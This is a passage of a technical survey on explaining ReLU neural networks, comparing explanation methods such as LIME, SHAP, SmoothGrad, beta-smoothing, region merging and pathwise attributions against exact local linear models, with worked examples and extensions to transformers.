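Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also want to avoid blaming explanation methods for weaknesses in the network. They compare explanations only between nearby inputs with similar logits for the predicted class, which they find by training a generative network for each image. On three image datasets, an older sensitivity score ranked the methods differently for well-trained and badly trained classifiers. For example, it placed integrated gradients last for the well-trained CIFAR10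 classifier but fourth for the badly trained one. Their new score ranked the methods in the same order for both.

A consistent ranking is an improvement, but inputs with similar logits can have different slopes. Kiourti and colleagues let the logit differ by up to 5 in their published examples. The outputs of the example pair differ by 0.06, so the pair would count as similar, and the exact slope would score lower because it changes between the two inputs.

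Their results also show why relying on stability is risky. SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest fidelity, a measure of how well attributions predict the change in output when the tester replaces features with baseline values. The low fidelity may partly be because SmoothGrad returns slopes, while the fidelity test measures contributions.

### Separating the network's change from the explainer's

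With an exact reference, a tester can split any change in an explanation of the slope into two parts:

E(x′) − E(x) = (w′ − w) + (error at x′ − error at x)

The first bracket is the network's own change, and the second is the change the explainer adds. The second includes systematic effects, such as binning and mixing between regions, and random noise. LIME produces this noise by design because it samples a new neighbourhood on each call (*When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, 2024). For SHAP, the exact Shapley values replace w and w′, and for integrated gradients, the exact path averages do.

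The tester compares the activation patterns of two nearby inputs. If the patterns match, the exact slope is the same at both inputs, so any change in the explanation comes from the explainer. If they differ, the tester uses bisection to find a point where the pattern changes. This means computing the pattern at the midpoint, keeping a half whose ends have different patterns, and repeating. Between (0.81, 0.79) and (0.78, 0.81), h1 is off at the midpoint, on at a quarter of the way and on at three eighths. The search converges on the point 40% of the way along, (0.798, 0.798). Twenty steps locate it to within a millionth of the original distance.

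The tester then extracts the slopes just before and just after the crossing. Their difference should equal v_i n_i. If it isn't parallel to n_i, either the extraction has a bug or there is still more than one boundary between the two points. A long segment in a large network will cross many boundaries, and bisection finds only one of them. Repeating the bisection on the remaining pieces finds more, and the jumps at all the crossings add up to the total change in slope. Where two boundaries are too close to separate, the tester can treat them as one and use the combined jump.

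Next, the tester runs the explainer on both sides of the crossing with several random seeds. A useful control is a second pair of inputs, the same distance apart but parallel to the boundary. For the example network, (0.81, 0.79) and (0.83, 0.81) are suitable because both have slope (3, −3) and output −0.44. Any change in an explanation of the slope between these two inputs comes from the explainer.

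Suppose the explainer fits a line to 50 samples in a window of half-width 0.1. At a single input, its coefficient for x1 varies between seeds with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so noise alone typically changes the coefficient by around 0.3 across the control pair. Using 5,000 samples reduces this to about 0.03. Across the boundary, the exact change is −3, but the explainer's average change is −0.6 however many samples it uses, because its window covers both regions. A window of half-width 0.005 lies entirely on one side of the boundary at each input, and would recover the full change.

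Using the same random seed at both inputs produces the same random offsets, which cancels most of the noise and makes the average change across the boundary easier to measure. But it also makes the explainer look steadier than it will be for users who run it with fresh samples, so the tester should measure noise with different seeds.

For a whole dataset, the useful numbers are the share of nearby pairs whose exact slopes differ, the typical size of that difference, and the explainer's error in reproducing it. The share depends on the network's training as well as its architecture. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) measure local complexity, the number of unit boundaries that cut through a small neighbourhood of an input as that neighbourhood passes through the layers. In several kinds of network, they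 observed boundaries moving away from data points late in training. The same explainer could therefore get a better stability score on a copy of the network saved later in training. Local complexity doesn't measure the size of the jumps, so it can't replace the comparison of slopes.

Without an exact reference, this separation is much harder. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) measured how often explanations of language models flipped when the text changed slightly. When the predicted label stayed the same, explanations flipped about 47% of the time for BERT and RoBERTa, two older text classifiers, and between 7.5% and 13.3% of the time for larger generative models. The paper concludes that the instability comes from the attributions themselves, not from changed predictions. Holding the label fixed rules out changed labels as the cause, but the models' local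 behaviour may still have changed. In the two-input example, the correct explanation changes completely even though the label stays the same.

*Position* (2026) argues that stability depends on both the model and the explanation method, so claims about a model's stability should be checked with several different methods. This is reasonable for transformers, which have no exact local model to compare with. For ReLU networks, comparing an explanation's change with the exact change in the local linear model gives stronger evidence than agreement between methods, because methods that average over similar neighbourhoods can all smooth away the same jump.

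## Making explanations steadier, and what each method gives up

The jumps in a ReLU network's exact slope come from its weights, so an explanation without them can't be the exact slope of the same network. Researchers have made explanations steadier by computing them from a smoother function, training the network differently, merging regions, and leaving out some of the active units.

### Softplus in place of ReLU

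In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019), Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed that an attacker can choose what an explanation looks like. In one example, they altered a photograph of a dog until its explanation resembled the explanation for a photograph of a cat. They used gradient descent to reduce the difference between the two explanations, with a penalty for changing the network's output. They repeated the attack on 100 ImageNet photographs for each of six explanation methods. Every photograph kept its predicted class, the outputs typically changed by around 0.001, and the alterations were hardly visible.

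Dombrowski and colleagues attribute the result to curvature. All the inputs with the same output form a surface (a line, if there are two features), and the gradient is perpendicular to it. Where the surface curves sharply, a short step along it changes the gradient's direction a lot without changing the output. In a ReLU network, the surface is made of flat pieces that meet in corners at region boundaries. The example network outputs 1.75 at both (1.05, 0.3) and about (1.017, 0.2), but the gradient turns 63 degrees, from (3, −3) at the first point to (3, 1) at the second.

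As with the fragile explanations in the previous section, the plain gradient is still correct after the attack, because it equals the exact slope at the altered photograph.

Dombrowski and colleagues propose β-smoothing, which replaces every ReLU with the softplus function, ln(1 + e^(βz))/β, but only while computing the explanation. Predictions still come from the original network. Softplus approaches ReLU as β grows, but its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 as the unit's input z increases, so a unit near its boundary counts as partly on. They prove that, in a softplus network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most βC times the distance travelled along the surface of equal output, where C depends on the weights. The bound tightens as β falls and disappears for ReLU, where β is infinite.

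In experiments, lowering β restored the original explanation of a manipulated image. Attacks aimed directly at the smoothed explanation were also much less successful. SmoothGrad gave similar protection, but it typically needs 10 to 50 passes, one for each noisy copy, while β-smoothing needs only one pass. For a network with a single unit, the two methods are provably equivalent if SmoothGrad uses a certain bell-shaped noise distribution and unlimited samples.

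The next table applies β-smoothing to the two neighbouring inputs from the previous section.

| Function explained | Slope at (0.81, 0.79) | Slope at (0.79, 0.81) | Change ÷ distance | Output at (0.81, 0.79) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | 150 | −0.44 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (2.64, −2.64) | (0.36, −0.36) | 114 | −0.44 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.65, −1.65) | (1.35, −1.35) | 15 | −0.26 |
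| Softplus, β = 1 | (1.47, −0.87) | (1.45, −0.86) | 1.0 | 0.96 |

The steadiest explanation describes a function whose output has the wrong sign. Dombrowski and colleagues found that a β of about 1 worked well for their image classifiers. That value is drastic for the example network because its pre-activations are mostly around 1 or smaller, so the right β depends on the network.

The smoothed explanation can differ between two networks that compute the same function. Doubling the incoming weights of h1 and halving its outgoing weights leaves the ReLU network's output unchanged for every input, but with β = 10 it changes the smoothed slope at (0.81, 0.79) from (1.65, −1.65) to (1.80, −1.80).

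With β-smoothing, the tester can still compute the exact reference w, because the deployed network keeps its ReLUs. But the explanation describes the smoothed network, which nobody uses for predictions. Comparing the two networks' outputs at each input takes one extra forward pass and shows how much they differ.

More recent work also explains smoothed functions. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) softens the units' on/off decisions with a formula instead of averaging over random noise. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) extends its stability theorem to ReLU networks by averaging the network's output over Gaussian noise. The theorem's limit on how fast the gradient can change is proportional to 1/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, so the guarantee weakens as the smoothed function approaches the real one. Even when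 σ is small enough that the two functions have nearly the same outputs, their gradients may differ at a boundary between regions. At (0.8, 0.8), the smoothed slope of the example network stays at about (1.5, −1.5) however small σ is, which is not the slope of either neighbouring region.

### Training a smoother network

A developer can avoid this mismatch by deploying the smooth network itself. The gradient can change between two inputs by at most the largest Hessian norm along a path between them, times the length of the path. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020) therefore reduce that norm with softplus units, weight decay (which shrinks the weights during training), and a direct penalty on the Hessian. Computing the full Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel, so they estimate its norm from random directions, each of which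 takes two backward passes.

They tested the approach on CIFAR10 by adding noise with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the input range and correlating the explanations from before and after. A correlation of 1 means the noise left the pattern of the explanation unchanged.

| Explanation | Ordinary ReLU network | Network with all three changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
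| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |

Networks with a β of 5 or 10 were about as accurate as those with larger values, and networks with a β below 5 were slightly less accurate. Moderate weight decay improved accuracy, but strong weight decay drastically reduced it.

A softplus network has no exact local models. A linear extrapolation over a distance r can be wrong by up to ½Hr², where H is the largest Hessian norm nearby, and a tester could report that bound instead of the boundary distance. Weight decay also works with ordinary ReLUs, and using it alone keeps the exact local models. Dombrowski and colleagues prove a bound for that case too, based only on the weights. But by Katende's argument, no such bound can shrink to zero as two inputs approach each other across a jump.

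In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) also train networks with a smoothed ReLU, made by averaging ReLU over Gaussian noise. They measure an explanation's graininess by its "expected frequency", which is higher when the explanation changes more from pixel to pixel. Across Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR10 and two sizes of Imagenette, with ten random starts each, expected frequency rose on average as the activation function approached ReLU. They argue that the plain gradient of a smoother network is already fairly simple, so there is less need to explain a substitute for the network.

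They also define an "explanation gap", the difference in expected frequency between explanations of the original network and of a smoothed substitute. The gap is a useful warning but a weaker check than a comparison with w. Reversing the sign of every pixel in an explanation does not change its expected frequency, so two explanations can have a gap of zero and still disagree about the sign of every feature.

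### Training for wider regions

A network can also keep its ReLUs and have its boundaries further from the data. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, add the boundary distance to the training objective. For each training example, they minimise

prediction loss − λ · min over i of |z_i| / ‖a_i‖

where z_i is unit i's pre-activation, a_i is its gradient with respect to the input, and λ sets how much the distance counts.

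This objective is hard to optimise directly, because the minimum depends on one unit at a time and the ratio can grow without limit as a_i approaches zero. Lee and colleagues therefore require every pre-activation to have a size of at least 1. If no pre-activation is exactly zero, the network can be rescaled to meet this requirement without changing its output or the boundary distance, by scaling up each unit's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights. They then relax the requirement into a penalty, much as a support vector machine does when it looks for a wide gap between two classes.

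Computing the objective requires the gradient of every hidden unit. Lee and colleagues obtain these gradients with about one forward pass per feature, run in parallel. A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 features, so at that size they use a random subset of the passes.

Widening the linear regions can reduce accuracy when the data require a bend. Suppose the one-input network from the first section has training examples at 0.9 and 1.1, and its bend at 1 is correct. Each example is 0.1 from the bend, and no bend between them can be further than that from both. Training can increase the distance to the nearest example only by moving the bend outside this interval, which fits at least one of the examples less well. A large λ therefore pushes the network towards a single linear function over closely spaced data. A developer should compare accuracy and boundary distance on test data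 at several values of λ, since distances at the training examples don't guarantee the same distances at other inputs.

The new network's local models are as exact as those of any other ReLU network, and they hold over larger areas. But they describe the new network, so they can't justify an earlier network's decisions. The objective also doesn't limit the size of the jumps. Changing the output weight of g2 in the example network from −2 to −4 would double the jump at its boundary without moving any boundary. Lee and colleagues similarly note that a stable gradient can still be large, so an input far from every boundary can be easy to misclassify after a small change.

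### Merging similar regions

Aletheia, a package by Sudjianto and colleagues, simplifies a network after training. It represents each region by the average of its training examples and links each region to its nearest neighbours. It then repeatedly merges linked regions with similar slopes and constants, and adds any group with fewer than about 30 examples to a larger one nearby. Finally, it fits a new linear or logistic regression to the examples in each group.

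Sudjianto and colleagues repeated the procedure 100 times on four datasets and reported average performance on test data. The chirp wave is a synthetic curve.

| Dataset | Measure | Original network | Merged model | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chirp wave | Mean squared error | 0.0486 | 0.0721 | 10.3 |
| Two concentric circles | AUC | 0.917 | 0.872 | 9.4 |
| Boston house prices | Mean squared error | 0.0074 | 0.0079 | 4.0 |
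| FICO credit data | AUC | 0.800 | 0.805 | 1.6 |

Merging hurt performance on the two synthetic datasets, where the true relationship is strongly curved. On the credit data, one or two linear models did as well as a network with thousands of occupied regions. Sudjianto and colleagues reasonably conclude that a deep network is unnecessary for this data.

However, the final regression fits the recorded outcomes instead of the network's outputs, so the merged model doesn't summarize the network. If the network has learned something wrong, the regression may correct it, which helps prediction but hides the error from an auditor. Sudjianto and colleagues also attach p-values to the new coefficients and describe the result as exact. These p-values concern the relationship between features and outcomes, and they are probably too small because the same outcomes were used to train the network that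 determined the groups.

Merging can also introduce jumps in the output itself. In the one-input network, the two most similar exact models are 0 (below x = 0) and 2x (between 0 and 1). If the data run evenly from −1 to 1 and the outcomes match the network's outputs, a regression on the merged group gives x + 0.5. At x = 1 this model outputs 1.5 and the model on the other side outputs 2, whereas the original network has no gap there.

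Merging local models is exact only if they are identical and nobody refits them. In the example network, the models on the two sides of the h2 boundary near (0.68, 0.33) are identical. For any other merge, a tester should compare the merged model's outputs with the network's and report the differences.

A further step, which Sudjianto and colleagues call flattening, turns the merged models back into a ReLU network. Each group's linear model becomes one unit in a single hidden layer, and training then continues briefly. The new network has its own exact local models, which differ from the original network's.

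On the home lending data, merging reduced 62 regions to three. One group held 85% of the examples, one consisted mostly of borrowers who defaulted, and one mostly of borrowers who didn't. Test AUC was 0.832 for the original network, 0.839 for the merged model and 0.837 for the flattened network.

### Explaining with some of the active paths

*Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks* (Lim, Jo and colleagues, 2024) explains only part of the network's computation, without changing the network. Its algorithm works backwards from the output and keeps a limited number of units in each layer, choosing those that raise the target class's score most. The explanation adds up the weight products along only the paths through these units. Two inputs in different regions can have the same explanation if the algorithm chooses the same units for both.

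Lim and colleagues argue that full unwrapping, which uses every active unit, is inconsistent. Their illustration is the network

a = ReLU(x2 − x1), b = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 4), output = ReLU(a − b + 2) − 1

At (1, 4), a is 3, b is 1 and the output is 3, so the prediction is the positive class. The exact local model is −2·x1 + 5. With the later biases included, the path through a alone gives −x1 + x2 + 1 = 4, and the path through b alone gives −x1 − x2 + 5 = 0. Lim and colleagues describe the second path as support for the negative class, although 0 is strictly on the border between the classes. In their view, the full model mixes conflicting support for the two classes, and the path through a explains the positive prediction more consistently.

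This is a good reason to show the two paths separately, but it doesn't show that the exact model is inconsistent. The exact coefficient of x2 is zero because the two paths have opposite effects of equal size. If x2 rises from 4 to 4.1, the network's output stays at 3, as the exact model predicts, whereas the path through a alone would raise it by 0.1.

In the example network, an algorithm limited to two units per layer keeps h1, h2 and g1 at both (1, 0.2) and (1, 0.3). It leaves out g2, which is off at the first input and lowers the output at the second. The pathwise slope is (3, 1) at both inputs, while the exact slope changes from (3, 1) to (3, −3). The pathwise explanation is steadier, but it gives x2 the wrong sign at (1, 0.3), where raising x2 to 0.4 lowers the output from 1.6 to 1.3.

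Selecting units can also make the explanation jump where the network's exact slope doesn't change. If the algorithm can keep only one unit per layer, it keeps h1 at (1, 0.3) and h2 at (1, 0.35), because their contributions to g1 swap order between those points. The pathwise slope jumps from (1, −1) to (2, 2), while the exact slope is (3, −3) at both points. When the selected path covers only the later layers, the method uses every active unit in the earlier layers, so boundaries there can still change the explanation.

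Lim and colleagues tested the method on VGG-16, an image classifier, with ten ImageNet classes. The insertion test adds pixels in order of their supposed importance, and the class score should rise fast if the explanation is good. The deletion test removes pixels in that order, and the score should fall fast, so lower values are better.

| Explanation | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.822 | 0.255 |
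| Gradient times input | 0.883 | 0.215 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| Blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |
| Pathwise | 0.936 | 0.179 |

The pathwise method ranked first on insertion and third on deletion. It beat the gradient and gradient times input, which use the exact slope, but this doesn't make it more faithful to the network's local behaviour. Adding or removing large parts of an image moves the input far outside its region, where the exact local model no longer applies. The scores also don't measure whether similar images get similar explanations.

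The examples of separate paths are more persuasive. For a photograph of a fox, one path highlighted the eyes and another the ears. For a photograph of a mantis that the network labelled a prison, a path for the prison class highlighted a background that resembled bars. The contributions of all the active paths, together with the biases, add up to the exact output, so a tester who reports all of them can show this detail without losing exactness.

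### Choosing by purpose

Someone auditing a deployed ReLU network should leave it unchanged and use the exact slope, along with the distance to the boundary and any nearby jump. A smoothed explanation is still useful, because a large difference between it and the exact slope can mean that the input is close to a sharp change in the network's behaviour, whether by chance or because someone manipulated it. The auditor can then inspect the neighbouring regions directly.

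A person who wants reasons for a decision, such as a rejected borrower, needs reasons that hold for realistic changes, so an averaged or merged explanation can be more useful than the exact slope. But the lender should test each reason on the deployed network. If the explanation implies that a higher credit score would improve the outcome, the lender should raise the score by a realistic amount, run the network again, and drop the reason if the outcome gets worse. This test is especially important for pathwise explanations because they leave out opposing effects.

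Developers who haven't yet deployed a model can change the model instead of its explanation. They can train for wider regions, use a smooth activation function and accept an error limit in place of exactness, or deploy the merged or flattened model. In the home lending case, the flattened network has three hidden units and therefore at most eight activation patterns. The lender could print all of the network's local models, and the flattened network is no less accurate than the original on the test data.

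## When the exact model is a poor account of the decision

An explanation that matches the exact slope correctly describes how the output responds to small changes in the input. But people usually want to know the reason for a decision, such as why a lender rejected an application, and even an exact slope may not explain that.

### A region where every coefficient is zero

At (0.79, 0.81) in the example network, the exact local model is the constant −0.5. Its slope is (0, 0), so gradient times input is also (0, 0), and neither feature gets any credit for the output.

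Yet the inputs do affect the output, in this case entirely by determining which region applies. Raising x1 from 0.79 to 1 crosses the line x1 = x2, switches h1 on and raises the output from −0.5 to 0.07. If a lender approved every applicant with a positive output, this change would turn a rejection into an approval. From the slope, the rejected applicant could learn only that tiny changes to either feature would make no difference.

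Methods that use points outside the region are more helpful. With the origin as baseline, the Shapley values are (0.695, −0.895), so x1 counts in the applicant's favour and x2 against. A line fitted in a window of half-width 0.1 has coefficients (1.20, −1.20). Its error relative to the exact slope is 1.70, but it correctly shows the direction that leads to approval. This error matters if the method was meant to recover the slope, but it doesn't make the slope a better answer for the applicant.

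### Why the input is in this region

The inequalities that define a region can provide some of the information missing from the slope. For the region containing (0.79, 0.81), the four inequalities reduce to two, x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 > 1.1.

Chu and colleagues use the term "polytope boundary features" for the coefficients of the non-redundant inequalities. For h1 these are (1, −1), so raising x1 or lowering x2 moves the input towards the boundary where h1 switches on.

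Chu and colleagues examined these boundary features in their clothing classifiers with non-negative, sparse weights. In the network for ankle boots and bags, one region held 7,988 of the 8,000 training images. It had two boundaries, one with features resembling a boot and the other a bag. Chu and colleagues find these features easy to understand, but a description that fits nearly every image can't explain why the network calls one image a boot and another a bag. The boundary features are more informative about the exceptions, such as three bags that were in a region of their own because a unit with boot-like features was off.

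Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026), in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*, use the region's inequalities to answer "why" and "why not" questions. Their method is intended for networks that control autonomous systems, where earlier methods often explained a simplified copy of the network. To answer "why", they take the inequalities, add the condition that the chosen class has the highest output, and remove any that are redundant by solving one linear programme per inequality.

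At (0.79, 0.81), the answer to "why rejected?" is that x1 < x2 and x1 + x2 > 1.1. Woods and colleagues call such an answer minimally complete, but only a description of the region needs both conditions. x1 < x2 is enough to explain the rejection, because the output is between −0.5 and −0.3 wherever it holds.

To answer "why not approved?", the method first checks whether approval is possible anywhere in the region. It isn't, because the output is −0.5 throughout. The method then changes one entry of the activation pattern at a time and checks whether the resulting region contains an approved input. If no single change works, it tries changing two entries, then three, and so on. Here, switching h1 on is enough. The inequality x1 ≤ x2 distinguishes the original region from the new one, so the method returns it as the reason the applicant wasn't approved.

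The applicant needs to know that approval requires x1 to exceed x2 by more than 1/6, but this answer leaves that out. At (0.81, 0.79), x1 is larger than x2, but the output is −0.44 and the lender still rejects. The algorithm has already found the 1/6 condition while checking the new region, so it could include it in the answer.

The search can also be slow. With 128 hidden units, there are 128 patterns that differ in one entry, 8,128 that differ in two and 341,376 that differ in three, and most of them correspond to no region. Woods and colleagues acknowledge that the worst case is exponential but expect the search to end early in practice. They report no timings. The search could avoid most of the empty patterns by crossing only the region's faces, which number at most about 16 on average in a network with eight input features.

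The number of switched units is also a poor measure of how much an applicant would have to change. A region two switches away can be very close to the applicant's input, while a region one switch away may contain approved inputs only at its far end. The smallest realistic change that leads to approval would be more useful to the applicant.

### Explanations over a whole range

In *Continuous Exact Explanations of Neural Networks*, Dethise and Canini describe the network over a range of inputs that the user chooses. They represent each hidden unit by an on/off variable and link the variables with linear constraints. The search for activation patterns then becomes a mixed-integer linear programme, and efficient solvers exist for such problems. Each time the solver finds a pattern that occurs in the chosen range, the method excludes that pattern and runs the solver again, until none is left.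 Each pattern gives an exact local model and the region where it holds.

Sampling could miss a thin region, but this procedure can't, apart from the solver's numerical tolerance. For the example network, suppose x2 stays at 0.81 and x1 runs from 0 to 1. The complete explanation has four pieces:

| x1 | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.19 | −0.3 |
| 0.19 to 0.29 | 0.08 − 2·x1 |
| 0.29 to 0.81 | −0.5 |
| 0.81 to 1 | 3·x1 − 2.93 |

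The rejected applicant has x1 = 0.79, which falls in the third row of the table. The fourth row shows that the output becomes positive once x1 passes about 0.977. Lowering x1 would also raise the output slightly, but never enough for approval. The slope at 0.79 doesn't show any of this.

Dethise and Canini applied the method to Pensieve, a neural network that chooses the quality of streamed video from 25 inputs. They fixed 23 inputs at their averages and mapped the decisions over the other two, the amount of buffered video and the network speed. As conditions improved, Pensieve's choice went from 750 kilobits per second straight to 1,850, skipping the available 1,200 option. A few explanations at single inputs could easily have missed this. But Pensieve may choose 1,200 when the 23 fixed inputs have different values.

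Dethise and Canini multiply each slope by the width of the feature's range to make the local models easier to compare. This scaled weight is meant to show how much the output changes when the feature moves across that range, which it does only if one local model holds over the whole range. In the third row of the table, the scaled weight of x1 is zero, although moving x1 from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.37. The list of pieces is therefore more reliable than the scaled weight from any one piece.

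The examples took between a few seconds and a few minutes to solve. Solving time has no upper limit, and Dethise and Canini say the method doesn't apply to image or language models.

### Too many coefficients to read

An exact explanation can also be too long to use. The slope of the coat and pullover classifier has 784 coefficients, one per pixel, and Chu and colleagues describe the resulting pictures as cluttered. Describing a region's boundaries takes even more numbers. A network with 35 features, such as the one for the FICO credit data, can average up to 70 faces per region. Explaining why one borrower is in one region would then take 2,450 numbers, with 35 coefficients for each face.

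Listing a region's corners instead doesn't solve this. Woods and colleagues consider corners clearer because they show each feature's range within the region. But the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of features, and the ranges can be misleading. In the region that contains (1, 0.6), x1 is above 0.55 and x2 is above 0.25. The point (0.6, 0.9) meets both conditions but is in another region, because its x2 is larger than its x1.

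Another approach is to train the network so that few coefficients matter. When Chu and colleagues required non-negative, sparse weights, the pictures for coats and pullovers became much cleaner and highlighted collars and shoulders. Test accuracy fell only from 0.868 to 0.867. The same constraints reduced a logistic regression's accuracy from 0.839 to 0.698, so the network's hidden layers seem to have compensated for the constraints. The researchers judged the clarity of the pictures themselves and did not test them with users.

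Høyheim, Skaaret-Lund and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning through Input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks*, prune much further. Their networks learn a probability that each weight is needed, and the final network keeps only weights with a probability above 0.5. Every input can also connect directly to any layer, so the network can learn a linear relationship without passing it through hidden units. On handwritten digits, a network with 935 weights reached 97% accuracy, while an ordinary linear classifier for the same images has 7,840 weights, not counting biases. The researchers claim that their method gives exact local explanations without external tools such as SHAP.

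One can also shorten an explanation by keeping only the most important features. Dethise and Canini averaged the weights over all regions, in proportion to each region's volume, and retrained a credit model on the top 12 of its 24 features. Test accuracy fell from 0.740 to 0.684. About 70% of the borrowers in this German dataset are good risks, so the smaller model did no better than approving everyone. The averaging may partly explain the drop, because positive and negative weights can cancel and a large region counts heavily even if it contains no borrowers.

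### Do exact models make explainers unnecessary?

Sudjianto and Zhang (2024), in *Model Validation Practice in Banking*, argue that LIME and SHAP are unnecessary for ReLU networks, because an exact linear model produces each prediction. Their paper is a practitioners' guide, not official guidance, but it takes regulation into account. US lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. Sudjianto and Zhang cite a 2022 circular in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau told lenders that using an opaque algorithm does not excuse them from this duty, and that they must ensure the accuracy of any explanation produced after the fact. An exact local model seems like an ideal way to comply with these requirements.

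The argument is convincing against using LIME to estimate the slope of a network whose weights are available, because one backward pass gives the exact slope. The argument is much weaker against SHAP, which Sudjianto and Zhang describe as approximating local behaviour, because even exact Shapley values can differ from anything the local model gives. The slope also can't provide the reasons that lenders must give rejected applicants, and for an applicant at (0.79, 0.81) it would provide none.

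Sudjianto and Zhang could reply that the slope is only part of the exact description. The boundaries and the neighbouring local models are exact too, and together they show that approval requires x1 to exceed x2 by more than 1/6. The lender can also answer any "what if" question by running the network on the changed input. This is a good reply and may be enough for a network with few features. For larger networks, the full description is too long for anyone to read. Even Gaines and Bi's small five-feature networks had about 5 million regions each. Someone has to choose which regions and changes to report, which is the same kind of choice as picking a baseline for SHAP or a window for LIME.

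The opposing position is that no single local ground truth exists, or that none would be sufficient. Akhavan Rahnama provides much of the argument for this, although he doesn't take that position. He prefers references from interpretable models because they avoid the blame problem, but he also shows that researchers disagree about which reference to use even for logistic regression.

In his example, the formula 2·x0 − x1 generates the data, and a logistic regression learns to classify it. He then compares four references that published benchmarks use or imply:

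- The derivative of the generating formula gives the same vector for every input.
- The model's weights also give the same vector for every input, but they describe the model instead of the data.
- Replacing each feature with its average and recording the change in the prediction gives the second feature almost no importance for most inputs.
- Multiplying each weight by the feature's value gives a different vector for each input.

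Akhavan Rahnama prefers the last, partly because he thinks a local explanation should depend on the particular input. That requirement is hard to justify. A linear function responds to small changes in the same way everywhere, so an explanation of that response should be the same everywhere too.

A defender of exact models can answer that these references don't conflict, because they apply to different questions. Once someone states the question precisely, it has one correct answer, which an explainer can get wrong. The sceptic's best response is that users rarely state the question precisely. They ask which features were important, and that question has no single correct answer to extract from the weights.

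Comparing an explanation with the exact model can show that the explainer failed to compute a stated quantity. This is a serious test for LIME on raw features or SmoothGrad, but it can't show that the quantity was the right one for the user.

### From small ReLU networks to transformers

Akhavan Rahnama objects that success in tests on logistic regression may not carry over to a black box. The same objection applies to tests that use a ReLU network with a dozen hidden units in place of a large language model.

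An explainer's failures on a small network are more likely to carry over to a large one than its successes. LIME's binning and ridge penalty distort the slope, and because they are part of the method, a larger network doesn't correct the distortion. If an explainer can't recover a slope when all its samples are in one region, we have little reason to trust it on a more complicated function. But success depends on the network. A window of half-width 0.05 gives the exact slope at (1, 0.2) in the example network, while in a network with smaller regions the same window might cover thousands of them. Error rates measured on small networks are therefore not reliable estimates for large ones.

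Text creates a further problem because a word can't be changed by 1%. Explainers for text usually delete or replace whole words instead, and a test of how well an explainer recovers a slope has little bearing on how well it handles such large changes.

An exact reference for the language model itself would be better. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) comes closest to providing one. It shows that a transformer's output for a given text can be written as a sum with one term per input token (a word or part of a word), where each term is a matrix multiplied by the vector that represents the token. The method worked on six families of open models, the largest model having 70 billion parameters. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error was about one millionth of the output's typical variation.

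Golden gets this linear form by holding three things fixed at their values for the given text: the attention weights, which determine how much the model draws on each token; the variance that each normalisation layer divides by; and the gates in the activation functions, which scale each unit's signal. A ReLU network's local model also fixes which units are on, but those stay the same throughout a region, whereas these three quantities change as soon as the transformer's input does. Golden says that the form is accurate only at the input itself and not in its neighbourhood, so the word "locally" in the title is misleading.

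Two linear forms can reproduce the same output exactly but credit different features. For example, the function x1·x2 equals 6 at (2, 3). Holding x1 fixed at 2 gives the linear form 2·x2, which has coefficients (0, 2) and credits only x2. Holding x2 fixed at 3 gives 3·x1, which has coefficients (3, 0) and credits only x1. The gradient at this point, (3, 2), correctly describes small changes, but its dot product with the input is 12, not 6.

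Golden's form involves choices of this kind. The activation block in Llama 3 multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input, and he holds one fixed and lets the other vary. A different choice would reproduce the same output with different matrices. The tiny error confirms that the calculation is correct, but not that the matrices assign credit correctly. He also holds the attention weights fixed, so a word that matters mainly because it directs the model's attention elsewhere gets no credit for doing so.

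The matrices are also very large. In a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, each has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million coefficients per token. Golden summarises them by finding the few directions that account for most of each matrix's effect and translating these into words. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", some of these words related to bridges and to the area around the Golden Gate. This is suggestive, but the method interprets the chosen linear form without testing it.

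A more recent tool averages instead of holding quantities fixed. To find out which words an internal state makes a model more likely to produce, it takes the matrix of derivatives from the model's middle layer to its final layer and averages it over many tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, an October 2026 paper analysing this method, points out that if the individual matrices form a curved surface, their average can easily lie off it. The average may then describe no actual state of the model, just as the average of the slopes on the two sides of a region boundary is the slope in neither region.

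A tester working with a transformer can still use the ordinary gradient as the reference for very small changes to the token vectors, and can check a claim about a particular edit by running the model on the edited text. But a transformer's gradient doesn't give exact predictions within a known distance of the input, as a ReLU network's does, so the tester has to measure for each text how quickly the predictions become less accurate as the changes get larger.
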